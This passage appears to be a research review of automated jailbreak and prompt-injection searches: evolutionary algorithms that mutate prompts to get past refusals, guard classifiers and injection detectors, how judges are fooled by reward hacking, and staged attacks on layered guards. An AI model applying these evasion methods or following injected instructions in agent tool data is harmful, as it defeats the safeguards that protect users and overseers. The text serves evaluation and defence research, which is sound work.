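fitness = log(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ)

Suppose the opening has three tokens. After one prompt their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so the product is 0.36 and the fitness is about −1.02. After another they are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the product is 0.081 and the fitness is about −2.51. The first prompt ranks higher even if the target refuses both.

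This fitness requires access to the target's internals, because the probability of a reply the model didn't give can't be calculated from its replies alone. It also differs from a guard score, because no classifier checks whether the text is safe. A reply can begin agreeably and still contain nothing harmful.

The simpler version of AutoDAN is a flat genetic algorithm that exchanges sentences between prompts. The hierarchical version adds a search over words before each sentence search. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then uses the highest-scoring words to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.

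In the four original notes, "assistance" appears only in C and scores 1. "Help" appears in A, B and D and scores (4 + 2 − 5) / 3, or about 0.33. The program therefore replaces "help" with "assistance" in A, B and D, which raises A from 4 to 6. It replaces "cheers" with "thanks" by the same method. The sentence search then runs and can combine A's first sentence with B's second, as before.

But the averages can be misleading. "Send" has a weight of 0 and "submit" a weight of 2, yet "send" gets the higher average, 2.5 compared with 2, because it appears in A next to "appreciate". The program would replace "submit" with "send" everywhere, and only a later mutation could bring "submit" back. A larger population would make such errors less likely. AutoDAN also averages each word's score with its score from the previous round, which reduces sudden swings.

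Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested each version on 520 requests. The keyword rule counts any reply without a stock refusal as a success. For the checked results, a language model judged whether the reply answered the request. The last column shows how well prompts that were evolved on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on GPT-3.5.

| Version | Llama 2, keyword rule | Llama 2, checked | GPT-3.5, checked |
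|---|---|---|---|
| Flat algorithm with a generic start and synonym mutation | 27.3% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| With the human-written start | 41.5% | 42.1% | 48.5% |
| With mutation by a language model | 56.2% | 58.5% | 66.2% |
| With the word level (hierarchical version) | 60.8% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The second level helped on Llama 2, but less than the better start or the language-model mutation did. On two less resistant models, it reduced the checked success rate, from 95.0% to 91.7% on Vicuna-7B and by about one percentage point on Guanaco-7B. Liu and colleagues also found that their genetic algorithm performed poorly when Llama 2 had a strong system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). They left the system prompt out of the main tests.

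Exchanging whole sentences did keep the prompts readable. A common filter rejects text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. On Llama 2, this filter cut the success rate of GCG, the gradient method that produces gibberish, from 45.4% to zero but did not change AutoDAN's.

The ablation did not test a version without crossover. The best evidence for crossover in prompt search is still the GPTFuzzer experiment, where crossover beat the other four operations when each was used alone. But GPTFuzzer used a language model to merge the templates, so the result is only weak evidence that mechanically cutting and joining text works.

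### Which operators work when a classifier provides the fitness?

Shelar and Desell's *ToxSearch* compares operators in more detail. It searched for questions that made Llama 3.1 8B give toxic replies. Each question's fitness was the toxicity score, from 0 to 1, that the Perspective API gave to the reply.

In early versions, the fixed-size population soon filled with questions on one topic, and the search failed to find toxic replies. Shelar and Desell therefore let the population grow and set its thresholds relative to the best score so far. Any prompt that scored at least 70% of the best counted as elite, so the elite could include several topics, though archives preserve variety more systematically. The program normally paired an elite parent with an ordinary one, and added a third parent when progress stalled or the average score fell.

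A second copy of Llama 3.1 8B carried out ten kinds of mutation and one kind of crossover, which fused two questions into one. A second kind of crossover paired sentences of similar meaning. The researchers ran the search ten times, each with 100 starting questions and 50 generations. The table shows average results for most of the operators. Unusable children include refusals by the mutator model and outputs that weren't questions. The change in toxicity is relative to the parent, or to the average of both parents for crossover.

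| Operator | Unusable | Became elite | Became elite, excluding unusable and duplicate children | Mean change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with an antonym | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Mask a word and fill the gap | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Negate the meaning | 18.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% | −0.07 | 0.12 |
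| Translate to Hindi and back | 20.1% | 4.4% | 5.5% | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Change the style | 40.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Write a new prompt from the ten best | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| Crossover by pairing sentences | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Crossover by fusing meanings | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% | −0.06 | 0.09 |

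Every operator lowered toxicity on average, so the search advanced by selecting the few children that scored higher than their parents.

Shelar and Desell recommend the small word changes, which rarely produced unusable text. The evidence that these changes also led to more elite prompts is weaker. After correction for multiple comparisons, 34 of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly in how often a child was unusable, but only one pair differed significantly in how often a child became elite.

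The paper also describes broad rewrites as highly variable, but the standard deviations only range from 0.09 to 0.13. Writing a new prompt from the ten best had one of the lower standard deviations. Its mean change looks much worse partly because the researchers compared each new prompt with the best of those ten.

The crossovers changed scores slightly less erratically than the mutations but produced few elite prompts. About three quarters of the children made by pairing sentences appear to have been duplicates. Most prompts were single questions, and in the published example the child is just the two parents' questions one after the other. A search with longer prompts would test this crossover more fairly.

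To see whether the prompts transferred, Shelar and Desell tried 437 elite prompts once on each of six other models. The average toxicity was 0.342 on the original target and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others, a drop of 30–54%. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest average of the six. The two Llama 3.2 models averaged 0.158 and 0.193 and refused far more often than the rest, although Shelar and Desell claim in their conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family.

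Part of the drop is probably due to chance. The target's replies vary at random, and the search scored each prompt once and kept the high scorers, so some of those would have scored lower on a second try with the same model. The original scores were also modest, with a high of 0.60 and an average well below 0.5, the cut-off for unsafe text in Harsh and colleagues' dataset.

### Language models as mutation operators

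Researchers used neural networks to generate mutations before chat models became common. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) altered its candidate texts with a sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one text into another. Large language models have since made this much easier.

Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, showed that a model can combine texts without instructions. Their program lists several parents and lets the model continue the list. Given the two film comments, the model might add "The film was surprisingly good", which combines features of both without reversing their meaning. They define an operator as mutation if it works from one parent and as crossover if it works from several, so the same model can do both.

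EvoPrompt instead explicitly instructs the model, GPT-3.5, to combine two parent prompts and then mutate the result. Guo and colleagues used it to improve ordinary task prompts, such as instructions for classifying news. The program measures each new prompt's accuracy on a set of examples and keeps the best of the old and new prompts as the next generation.

A second version of EvoPrompt uses differential evolution, an algorithm that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Parts that two surviving prompts share are probably useful, so the model changes only the parts that differ. It combines these changes with the best prompt so far and then crosses the result with another candidate. On seven language tasks with the model Alpaca-7B, average accuracy was 71.1% with human-written instructions, 76.3% with the genetic algorithm and 77.1% with differential evolution.

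OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving computer programs, also uses language models to write its new candidates.

A language model can repair the awkward joins left by mechanical crossover, and AutoDAN's ablation suggests that its mutations are better than simple synonym replacement. But every new candidate needs a call to the mutator model, which may refuse. In ToxSearch, which used a safety-trained model as the mutator, refusals were one reason so many paraphrases and fused questions were unusable. The child may also reflect the model's own tendencies more than either parent.

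Language models also make evolutionary search harder to distinguish from attacker-model rewriting. A model that paraphrases a prompt without being given its score is an ordinary mutation operator, since only selection uses the score. ToxSearch's broadest mutation gives the model the ten most toxic prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. This is close to rewriting from feedback, except that the result goes back into a population. This operator had the highest share of elite prompts among its usable children, but nearly half of its output was unusable.

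When a search uses feedback both to write candidates and to select them, as the one by Nasr and colleagues does, a high success rate can't show how much keeping a population of prompts contributed. A fair test would give the same model the same feedback and query budget but let it keep only its latest prompt.

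## How good a guide is a classifier's score?

Fuzzers and evolutionary searches keep whichever candidates score best, so a misleading score sends them in the wrong direction however good their mutations are.

### What a graded score adds

Suppose a message gets past the toy football guard only if a search replaces four of its words, and each word has ten possible replacements, one of which works. That makes 10,000 combinations. If the guard returns only "blocked" or "passed", the 9,999 wrong combinations all get the same answer, and a search that never repeats a combination needs about 5,000 queries on average. If the guard returns a score that falls a little with each correct replacement, the search can find the correct replacements one word at a time and needs at most 40 queries.

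With yes-or-no feedback, a search has no working candidate to build on until its first success, so until then it is close to random sampling. If one candidate in 200 works, finding one takes about 200 queries on average. Real scores help less than the toy score, because words affect one another and a change that improves the score may not lead to a working candidate.

A tester who sees only a yes-or-no result can still build a graded score by counting successes across requests, as GPTFuzzer does. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, instead ran each prompt 50 times, using 384 test prompts written by GPT-4o. They then gave a model pairs of similar prompts with clearly different success rates, and the model used the contrasts to improve the instructions given to the prompt writer.

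Pairs chosen by measured success rate improved the prompt writer more than pairs chosen from a single yes-or-no result. Luck in the single results probably explains much of the difference. If one prompt works 80% of the time and another 20%, trying each once ranks them correctly only 64% of the time. However, measuring the rates took 19,200 queries, 50 times as many as trying each prompt once. GPT-4o also served as prompt writer, target and judge. The experiment doesn't show whether repeating prompts is a better use of queries than trying new ones.

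### Saturated and poorly calibrated scores

A graded score helps little when it hardly changes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards from 2023 and 2024 on 12 datasets. On one set of prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had 90% to 100% confidence. Against such a guard, many early candidates would score close to 1. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 1.00 for both 0.996 and 0.999, hiding any progress. Anyone who runs an open guard can read the unrounded scores and still rank the candidates.

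The same study measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated guard is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

error = sum over bands of (share of predictions in the band) · |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 80% of a guard's predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 but an accuracy of 0.80, and the rest have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The calibration error is the weighted average of the two gaps, 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 13%. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%. On prompts produced by jailbreak attacks, its calibration error was 34.9%, although its F1 score was 92.8%. Newer guards may be better calibrated.

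Overconfidence alone does little harm to a search, which uses only the order of the candidates. It matters more to a tester who reads a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance that the text is unsafe. Uneven accuracy across target models is worse for a search. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60.0 on responses from Llama 2 and 91.2 on responses from Starling, another chat model. If a search uses this guard to compare responses from several targets, its ranking will partly reflect which target's responses the guard classifies more accurately.

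### Random variation and repeated tests

An open guard run the same way gives a text practically the same score every time, but chat models usually pick their words at random, so a prompt can succeed once and fail on the next try. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models with 7 to 12 billion parameters switched between refusing and complying when only the random seed changed. The average rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single response matched the verdict from repeated samples 92.5% of the time, and the study recommends at least three samples per prompt.

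Three samples can show that a prompt is unstable, but they are too few to measure its success rate precisely. The standard error of a success rate p measured over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a prompt that works half the time, the error is 10 percentage points after 25 runs and 5 points after 100, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

Selection makes the problem worse because it favours lucky results. Suppose 100 templates each have a true success rate of 10%, and a search tries each one ten times. On average, about one of them will succeed four or more times and appear to have a rate of at least 40%. The remedy is to run the leading candidates again and report only the new results, which takes far fewer runs than repeating every test.

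Running a judge repeatedly doesn't remove errors that stay the same from run to run, such as those caused by the phrasing of its instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a written safety policy. They reran identical inputs to measure random variation, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. The rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the random variation.

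### Selection magnifies a judge's errors

When real successes are rare, most of the candidates a judge passes can be failures, even if the judge is rarely wrong. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 5 succeed. The judge passes 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures, which makes it about as accurate as GPTFuzzer's judge was in its validation test.

| | Real successes | Real failures | Total |
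|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Passed by the judge | 4.5 | 19.9 | 24.4 |

The judge labels about 24 candidates as successes, but only 4 or 5 of them are real, a precision of about 18%. If 20% of the candidates had truly succeeded, the same judge would have passed 180 successes and 16 failures, a precision of 92%. A judge can therefore have high precision on a balanced validation set and still produce mostly false positives in a search against a strong target.

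The attack success rate is distorted even more, because one false success is enough to count a request as solved. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 20 failed attempts at a request is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. With 100 attempts it is 87%. A larger search budget can therefore raise the reported rate even if no attempt works.

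*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of grading repeated attempts. In one, a separate scorer picks the most promising response and the judge grades only that one. In the other, the judge grades every response and one pass is enough for success, so any false positive counts as a success.

The first of two partial remedies is to give the 24 reported successes to a second judge. If it has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it will accept about 4 real successes and 0.4 false ones. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, though, in which case the second check removes far fewer false successes.

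The other is to correct the overall rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. If s is the share of successes the judge catches and f is the share of failures it wrongly passes, the correction is:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) gives 0.5%, the correct rate. But if the tester had believed f was 1%, the formula would have given 1.6%, more than three times the correct rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such mismatches matter more as s − f gets smaller, because the formula divides by it. A search makes mismatches likely, since testers often measure s and f on ordinary responses and then apply them to the unusual ones that a search selects. The correction also doesn't identify which of the 24 candidates are real.

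### Searches that exploit the scorer

In a search, the judge's errors aren't random, although the calculation assumed they were. A candidate that gets a high score by mistake becomes a parent, and its children often share whatever caused the mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Open Sesame*'s agreeable reply about pest control is an example.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the problem with human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models and had an automated judge based on StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, screen the responses. People then rated 6,642 responses that the judge had classed as harmful. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the judge's positives were real. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.)

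One of the five methods, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. It uses no feedback to improve them, yet the researchers found that false positives made up an especially large part of its reported success. Another method, GCG-REINFORCE, uses the judge's verdict directly in its optimisation, which pushes its search more strongly towards exploiting the judge.

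The researchers also tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on the labelled responses. On average, these judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. That result applies to hard cases, because one judge had already marked every response as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the set lacked the obvious refusals that any judge would classify correctly.

Reinforcement learning can also train attackers to exploit the scorer, because it rewards whatever the scorer passes. Nasr and colleagues, who trained one such attacker, warn that safety classifiers used as judges are open to reward hacking, and give examples. They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded by exploiting the scoring.

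### How well do automated judges agree with people?

StrongREJECT replaced the keyword rule of early evaluations, such as AutoDAN's, with a rubric that also scores how specific and convincing the response is. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) show in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* that the result still depends heavily on which model applies the rubric. They ran I-GCG, a gradient attack, with each of three small models as the judge. The reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88% when the judge answered a simple yes-or-no question, and from 22% to 50% when it used the StrongREJECT rubric. Each figure comes from a separate run in which the judge also guided the attack, so the ranges reflect differences in what the attack found as well as differences in grading.

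Judges err in both directions. In *SARSteer*, a 2025 paper on audio-language models, people checked 500 of a judge's labels and found that it had missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but had flagged 43 of 314 safe ones as unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining the danger. The judge agreed with people on 91% of the labels, but in the example with 1,000 candidates, a judge with these error rates would count about 136 failures as successes, along with the 5 real successes.

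Other judges miss real successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label but still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of responses, because most were plain refusals. It usually labelled compliant answers as evasive, apparently because they were framed as fiction or history. A search guided by that judge would record no successes to build on, and the tester might conclude that the target was safe.

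Printing how often a judge uses each label would reveal this failure with no extra work, but it would not establish the true compliance rate. People who labelled samples from both sets found more compliance than the reference judge did, about 27% compared with 17% on the first set.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared three automated evaluators, used together, with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. Agreement was 89.0%, and the false-positive rate was below 5% for every target model. But the evaluators missed 33% of the successful attempts in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity, so a comparison between the two fields would be biased. The human labellers weren't subject experts.

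Newer guards can also disagree. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, used Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard as judges. It reports that the success rates measured with the two guards differed by about 30% for two of the target models.

### Did the guard miss the request, or did the request disappear?

When the guard is the target, a low score can mean either that the guard missed a message it should have flagged or that the search changed the message's topic. Suppose the football guard passes a rewrite of "Who won the football match on Saturday?" If the rewrite is "Who won the two-all thriller at the stadium on Saturday?", the guard has missed a message about football. If it is "Who won the baking prize on Saturday?", the guard is right to pass it.

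| | Guard labels it safe | Guard labels it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Text still carries the forbidden request | Missed request | Correct |
| Text has lost the forbidden request | Correct, but the mutation failed | False alarm |

The guard's score can't distinguish between the two entries in the "safe" column, so a search that rewards low scores favours both. Losing the request is often the easier way to get a low score. Checking that the new text is similar to the old one is a weak safeguard, since adding a single "not" can reverse a request while leaving almost every word in place.

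The most direct check is to show the altered text to people who haven't seen the original and ask them what it requests. If their answers match the original request, the guard has missed it. For a large search, testers can check a random sample of the texts that passed. They should mix in some unaltered requests to see whether the readers recognise a clear one.

Davis and colleagues automated a similar check for responses. In their method, a model reads only the response and reconstructs the request it answers. A second call writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and decides which, if either, matches the original. The response counts as a success only if the model chooses the reconstruction over the decoy in most of the comparisons.

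On human-labelled refusals, this method's average error was at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.3 for the StrongREJECT rubric. Its error was much higher on substantive harmful answers, at 0.425, because many of them didn't contain enough information to reconstruct the request. The method could also be applied to altered prompts, but Davis and colleagues tested it only on responses. A tester would need to compare it with human readings before using it on prompts.

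Testers can also send the altered text to a language model. If the response fulfils the original request, the request evidently survived the alteration. If it doesn't, the model may have refused, or the alteration may have made the request unintelligible. A harmless control helps to tell these apart. Testers can put "photosynthesis" in the template's slot or apply the same mutation to a harmless question. The model is unlikely to refuse these, so an answer about something else suggests that the alteration destroys requests.

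Counting non-refusals can overstate an attack's success. Bin Safi's study included 100 responses to encoded or obfuscated requests. The reference judge classed 99 of them as non-refusals but none as compliance. Many of the models' attempts to decode the text had produced garbled answers. Counting non-refusals would have given a 99% success rate for a method that, according to this judge, never obtained the requested content.

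### Ordinary prompt optimisers and a danger score

Prompt optimisers, such as EvoPrompt, improve a language model's instructions according to a metric the developer supplies. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual metric with a danger score from 0 to 1, which GPT-5.1 assigned to each response.

Three optimisers from DSPy, an open-source toolkit, rewrote the system prompt while the 150 harmful questions, taken from two public benchmarks, stayed the same. The table shows the average danger score of each model's responses, first with a simple one-line system prompt and then with the optimised prompts.

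| Optimiser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.645 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| GEPA | 0.236 | 0.469 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| SIMBA | 0.347 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.774 |

SIMBA produced the highest score on every model and raised Qwen 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.79. MIPROv2 beat GEPA on two of the four models, although the paper describes a consistent order with GEPA second and MIPROv2 third. All the runs used one random seed, so small differences, such as those between the optimisers on Gemini, may be due to chance.

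The choice of metric seems to matter more than the choice of optimiser. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found that optimising prompts for helpfulness on harmful queries lowered the attack success rate, because the optimiser added safety instructions without being told to. Optimising for other metrics raised the rate sharply with every optimiser tested.

The large rise for Qwen probably reflects a real change in behaviour. Published examples show the models moving from refusals to detailed help, and random variation could hardly account for a rise of 0.7. The exact size of the rise is much less certain, because GPT-5.1 was used both to guide the search and to measure the result. The search could therefore have found responses that GPT-5.1 scores too highly. Shamsi and colleagues call GPT-5.1 an independent evaluator because it belongs to a different model family from the targets,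 but it wasn't independent of the search.

The researchers reviewed 25 randomly chosen responses and agreed with the scores. Even with no disagreements, a sample of 25 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, and a random sample doesn't concentrate on the high-scoring responses, where exploitation of the classifier's errors would show. The average score of 0.79 could mean that most responses were extremely dangerous and the rest harmless, or that nearly all were fairly dangerous, so it shouldn't be read as a 79% success rate.

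The result also comes from a setting where the user can write the system prompt. People who run an open model or build on a developer interface can do this, but ordinary chatbot users usually can't.

A judge's score alone shows only that a search found responses the judge rates as more dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the success criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a policy. They argue that conclusions about safety concern the criterion, so those conclusions need evidence that the judge's scores agree with it. For an optimised prompt, getting that evidence means testing the prompt on new questions, generating fresh responses, scoring them with a judge the search has never used, and having people check a sample of the responses that judge passes.

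## What have such searches found when the guard itself is the target?

A low guard score may only mean that the text no longer contains the harmful request, so the most informative tests also check what the text does after it passes the guard. This is easy to test on AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as e-mail, because a program can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

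### An evolutionary search against four detectors

Nasr and colleagues ran their search in AgentDojo, a simulated working environment for agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 97 everyday tasks, such as managing an e-mail client or booking travel, and 629 security tests in which the data that a tool returns contains an attacker's instructions. Nasr and colleagues used 80 test cases and gave the search up to 800 queries for each.

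The search targeted four detectors of such instructions. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth was Google's Model Armor. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the mutations, and a separate model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 to guide the search.

The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The stock attack is a fixed text that comes with AgentDojo. The median number of queries covers only successful searches.

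| Detector | Stock attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The paper's text reports that the search had a success rate above 90% against each of the first three detectors, but its table shows exactly 90% for two of them.

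PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the stock attack, so the search had little to overcome. PIGuard stopped the stock attack every time and would have looked perfect in a test that used only that attack, but the search still succeeded in 71% of cases.

The search's success also depends on the model behind the detector. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Across the four models in the study, PIGuard lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, and PromptGuard by at most six. PIGuard therefore did protect the agents, though far less than its result on the stock attack suggests.

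With PIGuard or Protect AI in place, the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a detector. A modest false-positive rate can cause a drop this large because an agent reads many texts during one task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, an agent that reads ten texts has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their limited robustness if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

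These results don't carry over directly to guards such as Llama Guard, which look for harmful content. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested both harmful-content guards and injection detectors without attacking them. Llama Guard 3 caught only 30% of hidden instructions, and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, an injection detector, caught 16% of plainly harmful requests.

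### What the search needed, and how people compared

Nasr and colleagues tried one evolutionary algorithm that used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, and another that kept all its candidates in a single database. The MAP-Elites version worked better in a few settings, so they used it for the remaining tests without tuning it. They don't believe the choice of algorithm has much effect, but they give no figures for the comparison.

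Knowledge of the defence seems to matter more. MELON, another of the twelve defences in the study, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON and in 95% when the mutator model had information about how MELON worked.

The researchers also compared the search with the participants in their competition on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. These covered every defence the researchers had tested in AgentDojo, not only the detectors. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one participant succeeded in each of them.

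The collective figure favours people, since up to several hundred participants tried each scenario while the search had one run. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several attempts would probably have raised its success rate. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The search also had an advantage, because it received the detectors' scores while the participants did not know which defences they faced. The comparison shows that the search missed weaknesses that people could find, but not that a typical tester is better than the search.

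The competition also shows that a success rate can mislead, because it depends partly on what participants do after their first success. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The detector is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The competition rewarded short texts, so participants who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

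### Random edits against an unnamed filter

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the most dramatic figures for a content filter in *Open, Closed and Broken*. The team made 100 variants of each of four harmful questions, each about a different weapon, and sent them to an unnamed open filter and three language models. The table shows how many of the 100 variants succeeded. A variant succeeded against the filter if it was labelled "benign", and against a language model if the response contained information about the weapon's ingredients.

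| Target | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Closed language model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| First open language model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second open language model | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |

Unit 42 describes the method as inspired by genetic algorithms, but it lacks selection, the step that makes such an algorithm a search. The program applied up to 50 random edits to each question and tested only the finished text, so it couldn't keep the helpful edits and drop the others. The test therefore mostly measures how well the filter handles random noise. A guided search might do better, but there was almost no room for improvement against this filter.

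Unit 42 doesn't report whether the filter passed the four unedited questions, which would have taken only four more queries to check. If it passed them too, the edits achieved nothing. This is a realistic possibility, because some open guards miss most harmful texts on difficult benchmarks and an injection detector isn't designed to catch harmful questions at all.

The report also calls the variants meaning-preserving but doesn't describe any test of whether they kept the original meaning. Some edits removed words at random, so a variant could have lost the words that made the question harmful, and "benign" would then be the right label.

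The language models' responses help show whether the variants still conveyed the original requests. The closed model gave relevant information for 90 variants of the fourth question, which suggests that most of those still conveyed the request, unless the weapon's name alone was enough to prompt such an answer. For the first question, no model gave relevant information for more than 20 of the 100 variants. The rest may have been intelligible requests that the models refused, or nonsense.

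The results show that one harmful question can't represent a whole category. The closed model's rate rose from 5% to 90% when only the weapon and the random edits changed.

### Do prompts evolved on a language model also get past guards?

Someone without access to a guard can run the search on a different system and hope the resulting prompts also work on the guard. Two studies tested guards with prompts from genetic searches and got very different results.

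*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) includes the baseline that Unit 42's test lacks. It compares several safeguards on the same 100 harmful requests in three forms: unedited, with a fixed suffix added, and as readable prompts that a genetic search optimised individually. A guard model with 8 billion parameters blocked 96% to 98% of the prompts in each form. Another safeguard blocked every prompt with the suffix, so a test using only the suffix would have ranked it above the guard model, but it blocked none of the readable prompts.

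*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success against guards. It studies systems in which a language model writes several answers and a second program picks one. The paper's genetic algorithm builds on AutoDAN and did not use a guard during the search. It favoured prompts that made the answers resemble one another, and early in the search it also steered the answers towards an agreeable opening.

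The researchers then tried the prompts on Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two OpenAI moderation services. Prompts evolved on Llama 3.1 8B got past these guards about 82% of the time on average.

Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the choice of guards. OpenAI's older text moderation service let through the largest share of prompts in Nahin and colleagues' test. OpenAI's moderation service also did badly in GPTFuzzer's validation, so it may miss many harmful requests even without an attack. The main results don't show how many of the original requests each guard caught, so the 82% includes errors the guards would have made without the search.

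A high success rate on an easy model was a poor predictor of success on other models. With eight answers to choose from, the search succeeded on 99.5% of requests with Qwen3 8B but only 46.5% with Llama 3.1 8B, yet the prompts evolved on Llama transferred best. Nahin and colleagues suggest that a more resistant model forces the search to find stronger prompts.

### Guards on both sides of a language model

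Developers often place one guard before the language model and another after it, so a harmful request has to get past both. FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute built an open version of this setup around Qwen3-14B. In their paper *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) compare different guards under the same attacks and then attack the strongest combination.

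For the comparison, every guard's threshold was adjusted until the whole system refused 15% of a set of harmless queries. This prevented a guard from looking strong just by blocking more of everything. The test favoured the guards, because a 15% refusal rate is too high for most real products.

Each guard was tested against three existing attacks, none of which adapted to the defence. The requests came from StrongREJECT and from ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible harmless use. A judge compared each response with the original request, and only responses with the maximum harmfulness score counted as successes. This kept an attack from counting as a success if it had made the request harmless.

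Many of the systems performed poorly. Most were more vulnerable on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, although ClearHarm's requests should be easier to recognise. Among the dedicated guards, ShieldGemma did best against PAP, an attack that rewords requests persuasively, and was competitive against the other two attacks. But an ordinary Gemma 2 model with a few labelled examples in its prompt beat ShieldGemma, which Google fine-tuned from the same base model. None of the three attacks succeeded against the Gemma 2 system on ClearHarm.

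If testing had ended there, the defence would have seemed perfect. The researchers then developed a staged attack that targets the input guard, the language model and the output guard separately, then combines the results. It succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests against the same system. The staged attack was less effective than PAP on the unprotected model, so its advantage came entirely from getting past the guards.

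The staged attack, which isn't an evolutionary algorithm, shows how little feedback a search needs. Its only feedback was which of the three stages had refused a query, with no guard scores. To get a graded score, it tried each candidate on 16 requests and used the share that passed, much as GPTFuzzer scores a template.

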